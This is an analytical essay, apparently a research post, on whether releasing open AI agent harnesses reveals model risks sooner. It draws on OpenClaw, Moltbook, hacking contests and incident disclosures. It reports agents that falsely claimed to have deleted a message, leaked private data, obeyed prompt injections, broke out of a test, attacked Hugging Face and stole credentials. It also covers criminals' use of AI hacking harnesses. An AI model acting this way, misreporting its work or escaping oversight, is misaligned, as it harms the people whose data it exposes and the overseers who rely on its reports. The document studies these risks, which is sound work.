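A commenter on Christiano's 2023 post thought the first question about any release was whether people would have done the same thing anyway. The commenter's example was ChaosGPT, a version of the AutoGPT agent that somebody had told to destroy humanity. If users are about to build such an agent, an evaluator who first tries something similar in a controlled setting adds almost no risk and may learn something useful. But building a better ChaosGPT that users would not have tried, or would have tried much later, is probably a bad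 idea. The commenter said this reasoning holds even if Christiano was wrong about the safety of agents.

The commenter admitted that nobody knows in advance what others will try. The test can also mislead developers who watch each other. If each large company builds a dangerous agent because it expects the others to, they may all build one that none of them would have built alone.

A simple model shows how the behaviour of others sets the delay. Suppose other people rediscover a tool every r months on average, and each of them publishes it with probability p. On average, it takes 1/p rediscoveries before somebody publishes, so keeping the tool private delays publication by

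r / p months.

If r is 2 and everyone who rediscovers the tool publishes it, one developer's secrecy delays publication by two months. If only one in ten publishes, the delay is 20 months, so one developer's secrecy achieves much more when most of the others keep the tool secret too. But in that time about nine other people will have built the tool without publishing it, and if one of them is a criminal, misuse may begin before the public knows about the tool. These estimates also depend on rediscoveries arriving at a steady rate, whereas a new AI model may lead many people to the same idea at once.

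### The history of step-by-step prompting

In July 2020, some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, found a way to make the model much better at arithmetic. So did some early users of OpenAI's API, the service that lets other programs call its models. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, GPT-3 got most multiplication problems wrong when users asked for the answer directly, but it could often solve them if the user wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. Researchers later called this chain-of-thought prompting.

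The same page explains why writing out the steps works. GPT-3 has no working memory apart from the text in front of it, so if it has to answer at once, it guesses. Writing out the steps gives it somewhere to keep intermediate results and makes each step easier. Small gains per step compound, because one mistake ruins everything after it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve a five-step problem 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 99% per step, that rises to 95%.

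| Date | What happened | Months since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Users of AI Dungeon and the API discover the technique | 0 |
| January 2022 | An academic paper names it chain-of-thought prompting and measures its effect | 18 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1, which it trained to reason this way unprompted | 50 |
| April 2026 | *The Atlantic* tells the story of the AI Dungeon players | 69 |

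These dates fit what the people involved remember. janus wrote about the technique in 2020 and says it was not widely recognised until two years later. AtillaYasar says o1 came about four years after the users' trick. But o1 was not the first model to learn from such reasoning, since *NN Inner Monologue* describes training on step-by-step examples as standard by 2023.

Christiano says that people came up with the idea independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI's staff had discussed it before training the model. If one AI Dungeon player had kept it secret, that would probably have delayed its discovery by a few weeks. The players shared it, and GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely, but it still took a year and a half to reach a prominent paper. A developer who looks only at how long the wider world took to notice will greatly overestimate how long secrecy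 could have delayed the idea.

### What held the knowledge back

Christiano's explanation is that access to GPT-3 was limited and the technique did not yet work very well. Access was certainly limited. janus recalls that AI Dungeon was at first the only public way to use the model. The technique also seemed to help only very large models, which most academics could not run themselves.

*You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, an early account of an AI Dungeon experiment, describes results weak enough that someone who tried the technique for ten minutes could reasonably have concluded it didn't work. The author got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by splitting the job between two copies of the model. One returned the first item on the list, and the other kept a running total. GPT-3 made mistakes with larger sums, and the author almost gave up several times while looking for the right prompts.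 A reader who pasted in the opening question got a useless answer and asked whether there was a tutorial. The author replied that there probably wasn't one and that the reader had given up too soon.

Better tools might have helped that reader. AI Dungeon could not save more than one version of a story, and each new attempt took about 15 seconds. janus wrote a program that ran many games at once and displayed up to a dozen continuations side by side, and reports that the writing then improved dramatically. Loom came later, after janus got access to the API. But the first people to discover step-by-step prompting had only the ordinary game, so poor tools cannot have been the main obstacle. An open-source Loom in the summer of 2020 would also have been useless to anyone without access to GPT-3.

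This history weakens the arguments both for and against publishing. Secrecy would have delayed the technique very little, and openness informed few people until someone measured the effect on standard tests with a strong model. A short paper with good measurements in 2020 might have improved public understanding more than another interface.

Matuschak suggests in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that it may be impossible to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before release, because researchers learned so late that a public model was much more capable than they had thought. That may be too pessimistic in this case. If OpenAI's staff already knew of chain-of-thought reasoning, they could have tested it before launch, although they might not have found the prompts that made it work.

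Secrecy can also leave people who work on AI risk uninformed about a tool without delaying it. Another commenter on Christiano's post recalled that some alignment researchers had expected agents like AutoGPT and said little about them. The agents arrived in 2023 anyway and surprised many people who worked on AI risk. The commenter still thought most secrecy policies should stay as they were.

### How quickly people copy closed tools

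Open imitations of several well-known agents appeared within days of their launch. OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025. Two days later, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published an open version it had built in about 24 hours. The copy scored about 55% on the GAIA assistant tasks, compared with 67% for the original. The copy ran on o1, while Deep Research ran on a newer model that OpenAI had trained specially for web research, so the gap reflects the model as well as the harness.

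Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has models write programs and improve them over many rounds of testing, took about a week to copy in May 2025. The open version, OpenEvolve, nearly matched it on one published problem, fitting 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii (2.634 against AlphaEvolve's 2.635). That is only one problem, and DeepMind had made copying easier by publishing a paper on how its system worked. Imitations of Manus, a general-purpose agent, also appeared within about a day of its launch in March 2025, though their quick release doesn't show that they worked well.

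Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex CLI, an open-source coding agent, less than two months later. Withholding Claude Code's source therefore did not keep coding agents scarce for long.

Then Anthropic published the code by accident. On 31 March 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a file from which anyone could recover the original source, as AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) describes. The source contained 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files, and developers copied it to other sites within hours. Anthropic called the leak "human error in release packaging, not a security breach".

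Anthropic used copyright notices to have copies of the leaked code taken down. gentic.news' *Anthropic scrambles to contain major source code leak for Claude Code* reports that it later withdrew most of these notices and pursued only one repository and 96 copies made from it. Somebody had already rewritten the program in Python within 24 hours of the leak. According to IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'*, Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, argued that such a rewrite breaks no copyright and that Anthropic could not have it removed. He called it a clean-room rewrite, which normally means that the programmers work from a description and never see the original code. That would be hard to claim for a port made from leaked files in a day, so a court might disagree with him. But a court case would take months, and users could download the port immediately.

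A port written in one day may also lack features or fail on long tasks, and only a direct comparison with the original would show whether it does. The leak probably gave attackers little extra coding ability anyway, since METR had found that Claude Code barely outperformed a plain agent loop.

The same mistake could leak a more dangerous harness that a company wants to keep secret. A company that installs its harness on customers' computers has to prevent the mistake in every update, and it cannot recall the code after a leak. Running the harness on a private server avoids this risk.

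All these products were famous and their makers had shown what they could do, so people had good reasons to copy them and knew it was possible. A program that its author has never demonstrated attracts no imitators, so it may stay unique for years unless somebody has the same idea independently. Christiano also expects general ideas about agents to matter less than the tedious work of adapting them to a particular job. If he is right, a basic copy will appear quickly, but a tool refined over years to find flaws in, say, factory control systems will take much longer to reproduce.

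### Does delay store up a jump?

If models keep improving while a tool stays private, the tool's eventual release will cause a larger jump, as in AtillaYasar's analogy of a bursting dam. The table uses the multipliers from the earlier invented example, 3 for the best interface and 1.5 for the usual one, and the best model's capability rises from 10 to 20 units over two years.

| Month | Model's capability | With the tool published in month 0 | With the tool published in month 24 |
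|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 12 | 15 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 24 | 20 | 60 | 60 |

Early publication causes a jump of 15 units, from 15 to 30, while publication after two years causes a jump of 30, from 30 to 60. Secrecy still delays some capabilities. If 45 units is enough to do serious harm, capabilities reach that level in month 12 with early publication and in month 24 without it. But if the dangerous level is 60, they reach it in month 24 either way, and secrecy only deprives people of two years of learning from weaker versions.

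The late release never puts users ahead of where early publication would have put them. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* makes a similar point about proposals to pause AI development. Critics of these proposals say that computer chips would keep improving during a pause, so progress afterwards would be explosive. The post replies that this rebound is a second-order effect, while the delay is a first-order one. The rebound would outweigh the delay only if progress after the pause were so fast that researchers reached a given level of capability knowing less about alignment than they would have without a pause. The post accepts that second-order effects are sometimes larger, but puts the burden of proof on those who claim they are.

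In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical cases in which something external, such as a war or a ban, had stopped a technology's progress and better inputs had then helped it catch up with the old trend. He went through several hundred graphs of technological progress, from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies, and found no good examples.

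The land speed record came closest to catching up after an outside interruption. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet engine for aircraft. In 1963, a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they never quite returned to the earlier trend, and progress soon stopped again. Optical cables did catch up after a pause, but that pause happened because the next generation of cables needed three technical improvements at the same time.

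Heninger suggests that rebounds are rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled workers move elsewhere, and suppliers have less reason to improve an input when a major customer stops buying it. These reasons apply much less to one programmer's private tool. No government has to lift a ban, the tool needs no investors, and AI companies will keep improving their models whether or not AtillaYasar publishes anything. In this respect, interface tools are more like record-breaking cars, which accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, than like AI as a whole. His study is therefore weaker evidence against a jump from a withheld tool than against a jump after a general pause.

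Readers raised two objections to the study. One commented to AI Impacts that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Another, commenting on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, cited the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships until 1936. Aircraft improved in the meantime, and the commenter calculated that the American carrier fleet then grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger looked into it and found the naval tonnage data too unreliable to settle the matter. A third commenter pointed out that the United States was building carriers because it was at war. A fleet can grow because a government spends more, even without a technological rebound.

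A comment on *AI pause will likely backfire* suggests that progress may partly catch up after a delay, so powerful AI would arrive later but the last and most dangerous stretch of development would be shorter. How good this is depends on what people do with each period. Orthogonal's mathematicians could use the extra early years, but people who need to study dangerous systems directly would lose some of the time that matters most to them.

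If nobody else is building a similar tool, its developer can expect secrecy to last longest, but models will also improve the most before the public sees what the tool can do with them. The developer can limit the surprise by running the tool privately on each new model and telling a trusted evaluator how much the results have improved.

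## Whether open tools make risks visible sooner

Several open harnesses have become famous since 2023, so we can compare AtillaYasar's main claim with what happened. If publishing tools shortens the lag, people should have learned something true about existing models from each release, and sooner than they otherwise would have. Security scans, experiments and official warnings give a fair idea of what people learned. It is harder to judge how early they learned it, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the tool had stayed private.

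### AutoGPT and false reassurance

Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, 16 days after OpenAI released GPT-4. A user typed a goal, and the program had GPT-4 divide it into smaller tasks, search the web, save files and continue without further instructions. Similar new packages were soon coming out every few days, as Willison (2023) noted in *Thoughts on AI safety*. Anyone who followed them saw the basic design of today's coding agents nearly two years before Anthropic launched Claude Code.

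In practice, AutoGPT was less impressive. It got stuck in loops, forgot which tasks it had already tried and made things up. Each step required a paid call to GPT-4. At about $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens, 100 steps of 5,000 tokens each cost $15 before counting the output, so few people ran it for long. ChaosGPT, the version told to destroy humanity, reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and tweeted insults about people.

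An unreliable open tool can therefore lengthen the lag. In the earlier invented example, the best possible interface would show 30 units of capability and ordinary interfaces show 15, so the lag is 15 units. If people start to judge the model by a famous but unreliable agent that shows only 8, the lag grows to 22.

Nobody measured whether AutoGPT had this effect. Someone who concluded in April 2023 that agents were not yet dangerous was right, because GPT-4 itself was poor at long tasks and a better harness would not have helped much. The conclusion became a mistake only if people still held it as models improved. Some observers instead overestimated what models could do. Willison had a hunch that any model able to write reasonable summaries could run tools in this way, so a model on a laptop would be enough for truly impressive assistants. But AutoGPT was unreliable even with GPT-4, which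 was much stronger than any model that ran on a laptop.

A developer can make false reassurance less likely by explaining which failures come from the harness and which from the model, and by repeating the demonstration whenever a stronger model comes out.

### OpenClaw from release to official warnings

OpenClaw is a much better test, because it appeared when models could already do useful work for hours. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025 as Warelay. It runs on the user's own computer or on a server, and connects a model of the user's choice to messaging apps, email, files and the command line. It keeps a memory between conversations and runs the model at intervals to check whether anything needs attention. Users can add "skills", which are folders of instructions written by other people.

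The program, then called Clawdbot, became hugely popular in January 2026 and was renamed twice in the last week of that month.

| Date | What happened | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Steinberger publishes the first version | 0 |
| 27 January 2026 | A security company reports hundreds of exposed control panels | 64 |
| 29 January | The developers release a security patch | 66 |
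| 5 February | News of the first warning from China's industry ministry | 73 |
| 12 February | An academic study of agents that run on OpenClaw appears | 80 |
| 25 February | Thailand's computer emergency team publishes a notice | 93 |
| 10 March | China's computer emergency team issues an alert | 106 |

The first findings were about bad installations. Constantinescu (2026), in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks*, described live control panels that anyone who knew where to look could open. At about the same time, 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reported that a hacker had demonstrated that an attacker could get in through a shop attached to the project. By 31 January, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* had counted 21,639 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the internet. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*,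 reports more than 30,000 from 27 January to 8 February.

VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat* dates a Chinese ministry's warning to nine days after the first report of exposed panels. The ministry advised organisations to check what they had exposed and to control who could log in, but did not ban the program, according to Channel Africa's *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent*. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026) reports that criminals also impersonated the project during its name changes.

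In March, China's cybersecurity emergency team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", as Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*. By then, the country's major cloud companies were offering one-click installation. The day after the warning, the national vulnerability database issued guidelines listing six things to do and six to avoid, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). The authorities also restricted the program's use in banks and state bodies that month.

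The first official warning about OpenClaw came 73 days after its release, but the tool had few users for much of that time. The warning came less than two weeks after the first reports of trouble, which is fast for a government. That speed supports AtillaYasar's view that a popular tool gets attention that a report on the same models might not.

Repairs were slower. The patch of 29 January fixed known flaws, but HEAL Security reported that 78% of the exposed copies were still running older versions when researchers checked. OpenClaw's developers could not update other people's installations, so users remained exposed after the danger was widely known. They had also been exposed before anyone warned them, so date M came before date K and the warning time was negative.

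### Risks revealed and risks created

OpenClaw created the risk of exposed control panels. Nobody could have been harmed by one if Steinberger had kept the program to himself, so discovering the risk quickly doesn't justify releasing the program. The same is true of malicious skills, weak default settings and fake copies of the software. A finding supports AtillaYasar's argument only if it concerns something that would still be dangerous if people used the same model with another harness.

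*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between contingent failures, which better engineering could probably fix, and fundamental ones, which may require a different design of agent. Its main example of a fundamental failure is prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it was only supposed to read. A model receives its owner's instructions and the text of a stranger's email as one series of tokens, so it has no reliable way to tell them apart.

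OpenClaw revealed this weakness to many new users, but security researchers had known of it since 2022. OpenClaw also made it more harmful by giving models access to people's mail, files and passwords. Researchers quoted by HEAL Security similarly argue that agents in general inherit old weaknesses and make the consequences worse. A tool can therefore partly reveal and partly create the same failure.

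To see what would go wrong, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, with email accounts, a shared chat service and almost no restrictions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. They found at least ten significant security breaches.

One agent disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret, then reported that it had deleted the message, which was still in the mailbox. It also gave a list of 124 emails to someone who was not its owner. Another agent refused to give a researcher a Social Security number but later sent an entire email containing it. In other cases the agents did better. Two of them rejected a message from a researcher impersonating their owner, and one warned another about a pattern of suspicious requests.

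These cases prove that such failures can happen, but the researchers did not try to estimate how often they do. They also chose to give the agents unusually free access to their machines. Still, the false reports of success matter beyond OpenClaw, because any harness that lets a model act and then describe its actions could have the same problem.

In the experiment, one agent spent several hours setting up an email service, comparing providers and correcting its own mistakes. But most agents got stuck during installation and needed a person's help, and they rarely used the features that let them pursue a goal on their own initiative. Some of those features were faulty until an update in the second week of February, but the agents did not start using them unprompted afterwards. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents took actions suited to a highly autonomous system but could not recognise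 when a task was beyond them.

Openness made this study easier because the team could install OpenClaw without a company's permission, choose the models and inspect the agents' memory files. A second early study, *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026), reused risk scenarios from benchmarks for earlier agents. The agent's overall safety rate was 58.9%, and it fell to zero when the user's intentions were ambiguous, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026).

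Because those scenarios already existed, researchers could have found similar weaknesses in other agents. OpenClaw's popularity gave them a reason to look and others a reason to read the results. By May, there was enough research to survey. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that a failure in the model can spread to connected programs and that one compromised agent can affect others.

Knowledge of the risks reached different audiences at different times. On 12 February, Goldman (2026) relayed experts' warnings to readers of a business magazine in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* argues that much of the research was too technical for ordinary users, and offers them a plain guide and a skill that changes important security settings. It appeared in June, more than four months after the first reports of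 exposed panels. Outsiders could write such a skill because OpenClaw accepts additions from anyone, but this also let in malicious ones.

### Moltbook and staged demonstrations

The most striking evidence came from Moltbook, a forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post, and most of them ran on OpenClaw. Within days, the agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion and writing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

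Much of this was probably the work of people. The site's database was so badly protected that anyone could post as any agent, and its 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how much of the activity was autonomous. OpenClaw agents normally visit the forum at regular intervals, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore measured how regularly each agent posted, using the coefficient of variation:

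coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

For example, an agent that waits 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts has a coefficient of about 0.2. One that waits 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a coefficient of about 1.3. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

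Li also traced six viral episodes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one came from the site's own instructions, and one showed a mixed pattern. At one point, four accounts produced about a third of all comments.

The timing method has one good independent check. After the security breach, Moltbook closed for about 44 hours, and every agent's owner had to log it in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits with people being closely involved with those accounts. But timing had no significant connection with promotional language in the posts, which should also indicate human influence, or with the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. Li interprets these measures as reflecting different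 kinds of influence. Alternatively, timing may be a rather poor guide, since a person can write posts and schedule them at regular intervals.

The exact percentages may therefore be wrong, but the open database was enough to make screenshots untrustworthy. This is a second way openness can lengthen the lag. Anyone can make an open tool produce something dramatic, film it and leave out the prompts. Some viewers will then overrate the models, while others will learn that the demonstration was staged and be less willing to believe the next one, even if it is real.

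Moltbook contained fake manifestos, but it also provided some real evidence about AI agents. Tens of thousands of them read and answered each other's posts, whereas researchers had previously studied such interaction mainly in small simulations. Most of the interaction was shallow. Almost 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and agents rarely reciprocated. Willison dismissed the content as slop but also saw it as evidence that agents had become much more powerful in a few months.

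Researchers could correct the exaggerations because the posts were public. Li's paper appeared 15 days after the forum opened. By May, *The Moltbook Files* (2026) had compared several collections of the forum's posts and listed studies of more worrying behaviour, including agents that coordinated and stole the keys that programs use to log in to services. If the same agents had talked on private servers, outsiders could not have checked the manifestos or the thefts.

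### Hacking contests for AI agents

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found a cheaper and more controlled way to learn what people can do with existing models. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two "capture the flag" hacking contests, in which competitors exploit deliberate flaws in programs to find hidden strings of text. Outside teams could enter AI agents in both contests.

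Their reason was that evaluators had often underestimated models. Meta had reported that models succeeded at 5% of one type of hacking task and 24% of another, but a team at Google reached 100% and 76% with simple changes to the agent. On another benchmark, GPT-4o's score rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work. If several teams compete for a prize, the result depends less on one team's skill or effort.

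The first contest ran for 48 hours in March 2025 and offered $7,500 in prizes. It had 20 challenges in breaking codes and analysing programs, all of which an agent could solve on its own machine. The second, held a week later, was an established contest with 62 challenges that the AI agents attempted.

| Agent | First contest, solved | Rank among 403 teams | Second contest, solved | Rank among 8,129 teams |
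|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20 | 20 | 20 of 62 | 859 |
| Palisade, Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | – | – |
| imperturbable | 19 | 33 | – | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | – | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | – | – |
| Palisade, React&Plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
| Palisade, Aider | – | – | 3 | 2,953 |

The best agent finished in roughly the top 5% of the first contest and the top 10% of the second. These rankings slightly overstate its performance, because many registered teams solved nothing. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, it was in the top 13% and the top 21%. Based on the second contest, Petrov and Volkov estimate that agents could solve about half of the challenges that took a typical participant an hour.

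Palisade set the first contest's difficulty so that its own React&Plan agent would solve about half of the challenges. Four agents each solved 19, so an evaluation based on React&Plan alone would have considerably underestimated what agents could do. But one of the four was Palisade's second entry, ordinary Claude Code with instructions for this type of contest, so Palisade could have learned almost as much by trying one more popular tool as it did by inviting outsiders.

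CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their harness and the individual behind imperturbable spent 17, but both agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges in the first contest. Because both were so close to the maximum score, the contest could not show whether the extra work had made CAI better. Palisade's agents did far worse than CAI in the second contest, but their failure was largely what METR calls spurious, because about two-thirds of the challenges required an agent to interact with other machines, which Palisade's harness was not built to do.

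The contest was an open competition, but entrants did not have to publish their code, and the public learned the result from the ranking. Existing tools still helped entrants. The 17 hours went into adapting Claude Code and a research agent called EnIGMA, and building everything from scratch would presumably have taken much longer. An open tool can thus make it easier for outsiders to discover what a model can do, but it also makes the same work easier for attackers.

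A contest can miss the most capable people. Palisade invited nine start-ups that sell AI hacking services, and none accepted, though CAI's developers asked to join without a targeted invitation. A company that has customers may see no benefit in a public ranking, and a criminal certainly won't. The results are therefore a minimum estimate of AI's hacking ability.

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that CAI captured 41 of 45 flags in a later contest and won $50,000. They argue that such contests have become too easy for good agents, and that contests in which teams attack and defend systems at the same time would be a better test. The developers reported these results themselves, and the contests differed in difficulty, so the improvement from 20 of 62 challenges is only a rough measure of progress. But officials can follow a public series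 of results like this over time, which they could not do with a single demonstration.

### Use that nobody can see

Third, openness can lengthen the lag because people can use an open tool without leaving a central record. Censys could count exposed copies of OpenClaw because their owners had put them on the public internet. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and its documentation recommends a secure connection for remote use. A scan therefore finds mostly careless users and misses criminals who keep their copies off the public internet.

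A company that runs a model for its customers can see much more. In November 2025, Anthropic published a report on an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was working for the Chinese state. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. The group was using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions in each operation. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities.

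The public learned about the break-ins roughly two months after Anthropic did, and learned more than it could have from the victims' own records. A victim can see that somebody has broken in but may not be able to tell how much of the work a model did. Anthropic could see the requests, and also noticed that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. But outsiders had to trust the company, and some security researchers complained that its report lacked the technical details they would need to check it.

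This record still exists when people connect an open harness to a hosted model. Most of the evidence disappears only when the model also runs on private machines. For example, two of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* sent their requests to Anthropic, so Anthropic could in principle have noticed misuse even though the harness, OpenClaw, is open.

Hosted services can give an early warning even if they miss most misuse, because catching one attacker is enough to discover that a harness works. Suppose 100 attackers adopt a new open harness, and a company has a 5% chance each month of detecting each attacker who uses its hosted model. If 70 of them use the hosted model, the chance that the company catches at least one in the first month is 1 − 0.95⁷⁰, or 97%. If only three use it because the rest have moved to open-weight models, the chance falls to 14%. The warning would also be less reliable if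 attackers shared methods of avoiding detection, because the company might then miss all of them together.

### Delays under closed development

If powerful agents stay inside companies, outsiders depend on those companies to report what happens. Several incidents in 2026 give an idea of how long reporting takes.

| Incident | When it happened | When others learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files | 18 June | The Australian government was informed on 10 September | 84 days |
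| Claude models breached three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest breach |
| A Gemini model broke out of a test | May | Google confirmed it in September | 93 to 152 days |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | 3 to 5 days |

The ranges are for incidents where only the month is clear. The first three took around three months or more, while the attack on Hugging Face took a few days. Hugging Face noticed the attack and had its own reasons to disclose it.

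The dates do not show why the other disclosures took so long. A company may have noticed an incident immediately and kept quiet, or found it only when staff reviewed old records. A legal deadline that starts when the company finds out would help only in the first case, while better monitoring would help in the second. Companies may also need time to repair a flaw before describing it, and security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days for repairs before publishing. That custom applies to publication, so it does not explain why a government should wait 84 days to hear that an agent has opened its files.

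These delays are only a rough proxy for the discourse lag, because an incident can stay secret while the capability behind it is already well known. Anthropic had said publicly since April that its Mythos models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, so when it disclosed the breaches at the end of July, people learned more about what could happen in a badly configured test than about what the models could do.

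An incident can also become public before its cause and scale are known. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three to five days after it happened, but the disclosure alone did not show that AI agents could carry out such an attack. OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The scale became public only on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack, when independent investigators published their findings. One of them, METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

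The incidents in the table are also a biased sample, because an incident that a company never discloses has no delay to measure. The true average delay could be much longer. But journalists and officials were paying unusually close attention to AI companies by September, which may have brought out old incidents that would otherwise have stayed secret. If so, the delays in the table may be longer than those for new incidents will be.

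Comparing these figures directly with OpenClaw's 64 days would also be unfair, because that count starts when Steinberger published a program, whereas the counts for closed companies start when something went wrong. Moltbook is a closer match. Journalists reported its unprotected database three days after the site opened, about as quickly as Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems. In both cases, somebody outside the organisation responsible could see the problem and was free to talk about it. Publishing a harness lets more people find and discuss problems in the software or in how a model behaves with it, but it would not have helped the Australian government find out which files an OpenAI agent had opened in June.

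## Whom an open tool helps most

Hospital technicians, criminals and developers of stronger AI models can all download an open harness. Whether releasing it makes the world safer depends largely on which of them it helps most. The best evidence comes from computer security, because firms that investigate break-ins publish much of what they find.

### How soon attackers used the tools

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Since 2025, programmers have published several open harnesses that let a language model do much of this work.

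HexStrike AI connects models such as Claude and GPT to more than 150 security programs. It became public in July, according to Cybernews' *Cybercrime revolutionized with an AI “brain” that unleashes automated cyberattack mayhem*. On 26 August, the software company Citrix disclosed three flaws in its network products, and people on criminal forums then claimed that HexStrike could exploit such flaws in under ten minutes instead of days. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) claims that attackers tried to use the tool within hours of its release, but those hours count from the Citrix disclosure.

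Some of them also had lists of vulnerable machines to sell, so they had a reason to boast. Check Point Research (2026) points out that the most capable attackers leave few traces on forums. Forum posts may therefore overstate how much a tool helps ordinary criminals and miss the people it helps most.

Firmer evidence appeared in May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described how a group with suspected links to China used HexStrike and a similar tool, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The account covers reconnaissance and searching for flaws, which can come well before a break-in.

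The evidence is weaker for Villager, which a Chinese group called Cyberspike released on 23 July 2025. *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) reports 10,030 downloads in about two months but names no victim. Researchers and automated copying services also download packages, so the number of attackers who downloaded Villager is unknown. Cyberspike's history is more concerning, since one of its earlier products contained AsyncRAT, a well-known program for spying on other people's computers.

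Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* found CyberStrikeAI running on a server that Amazon had linked to a criminal campaign, and recorded traffic between that server and the kind of device the campaign targeted. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes the campaign, in which a Russian-speaking criminal broke into more than 600 network security devices in early 2026 with the help of commercial AI services. The attacker had the tool, but the evidence doesn't show how many of the break-ins depended on it. The campaign exploited no software flaws and relied on exposed login points and weak passwords.

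ARTEX spread much faster than the others. A user called Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026, and Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that Microsoft traced its use by attackers back to August.

| Tool | Release | First sign of use by attackers | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| HexStrike AI | July 2025 | Forum claims in late August 2025 | 4 to 8 weeks |
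| Villager | 23 July 2025 | No named victim by 11 September 2025 | – |
| CyberStrikeAI | 8 November 2025 | On an attacker's server in late January 2026 | 10 to 12 weeks |
| ARTEX | 26 July 2026 | Break-ins from August 2026 | 1 to 5 weeks |

These are the earliest known uses, so the true intervals may be shorter. For three of the four tools, the observed interval was less than three months.

### What attackers did with ARTEX

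An ARTEX user sets a goal, and a group of AI agents plans and carries out the steps. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which the suspects had stolen about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. It also reports that a Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine.

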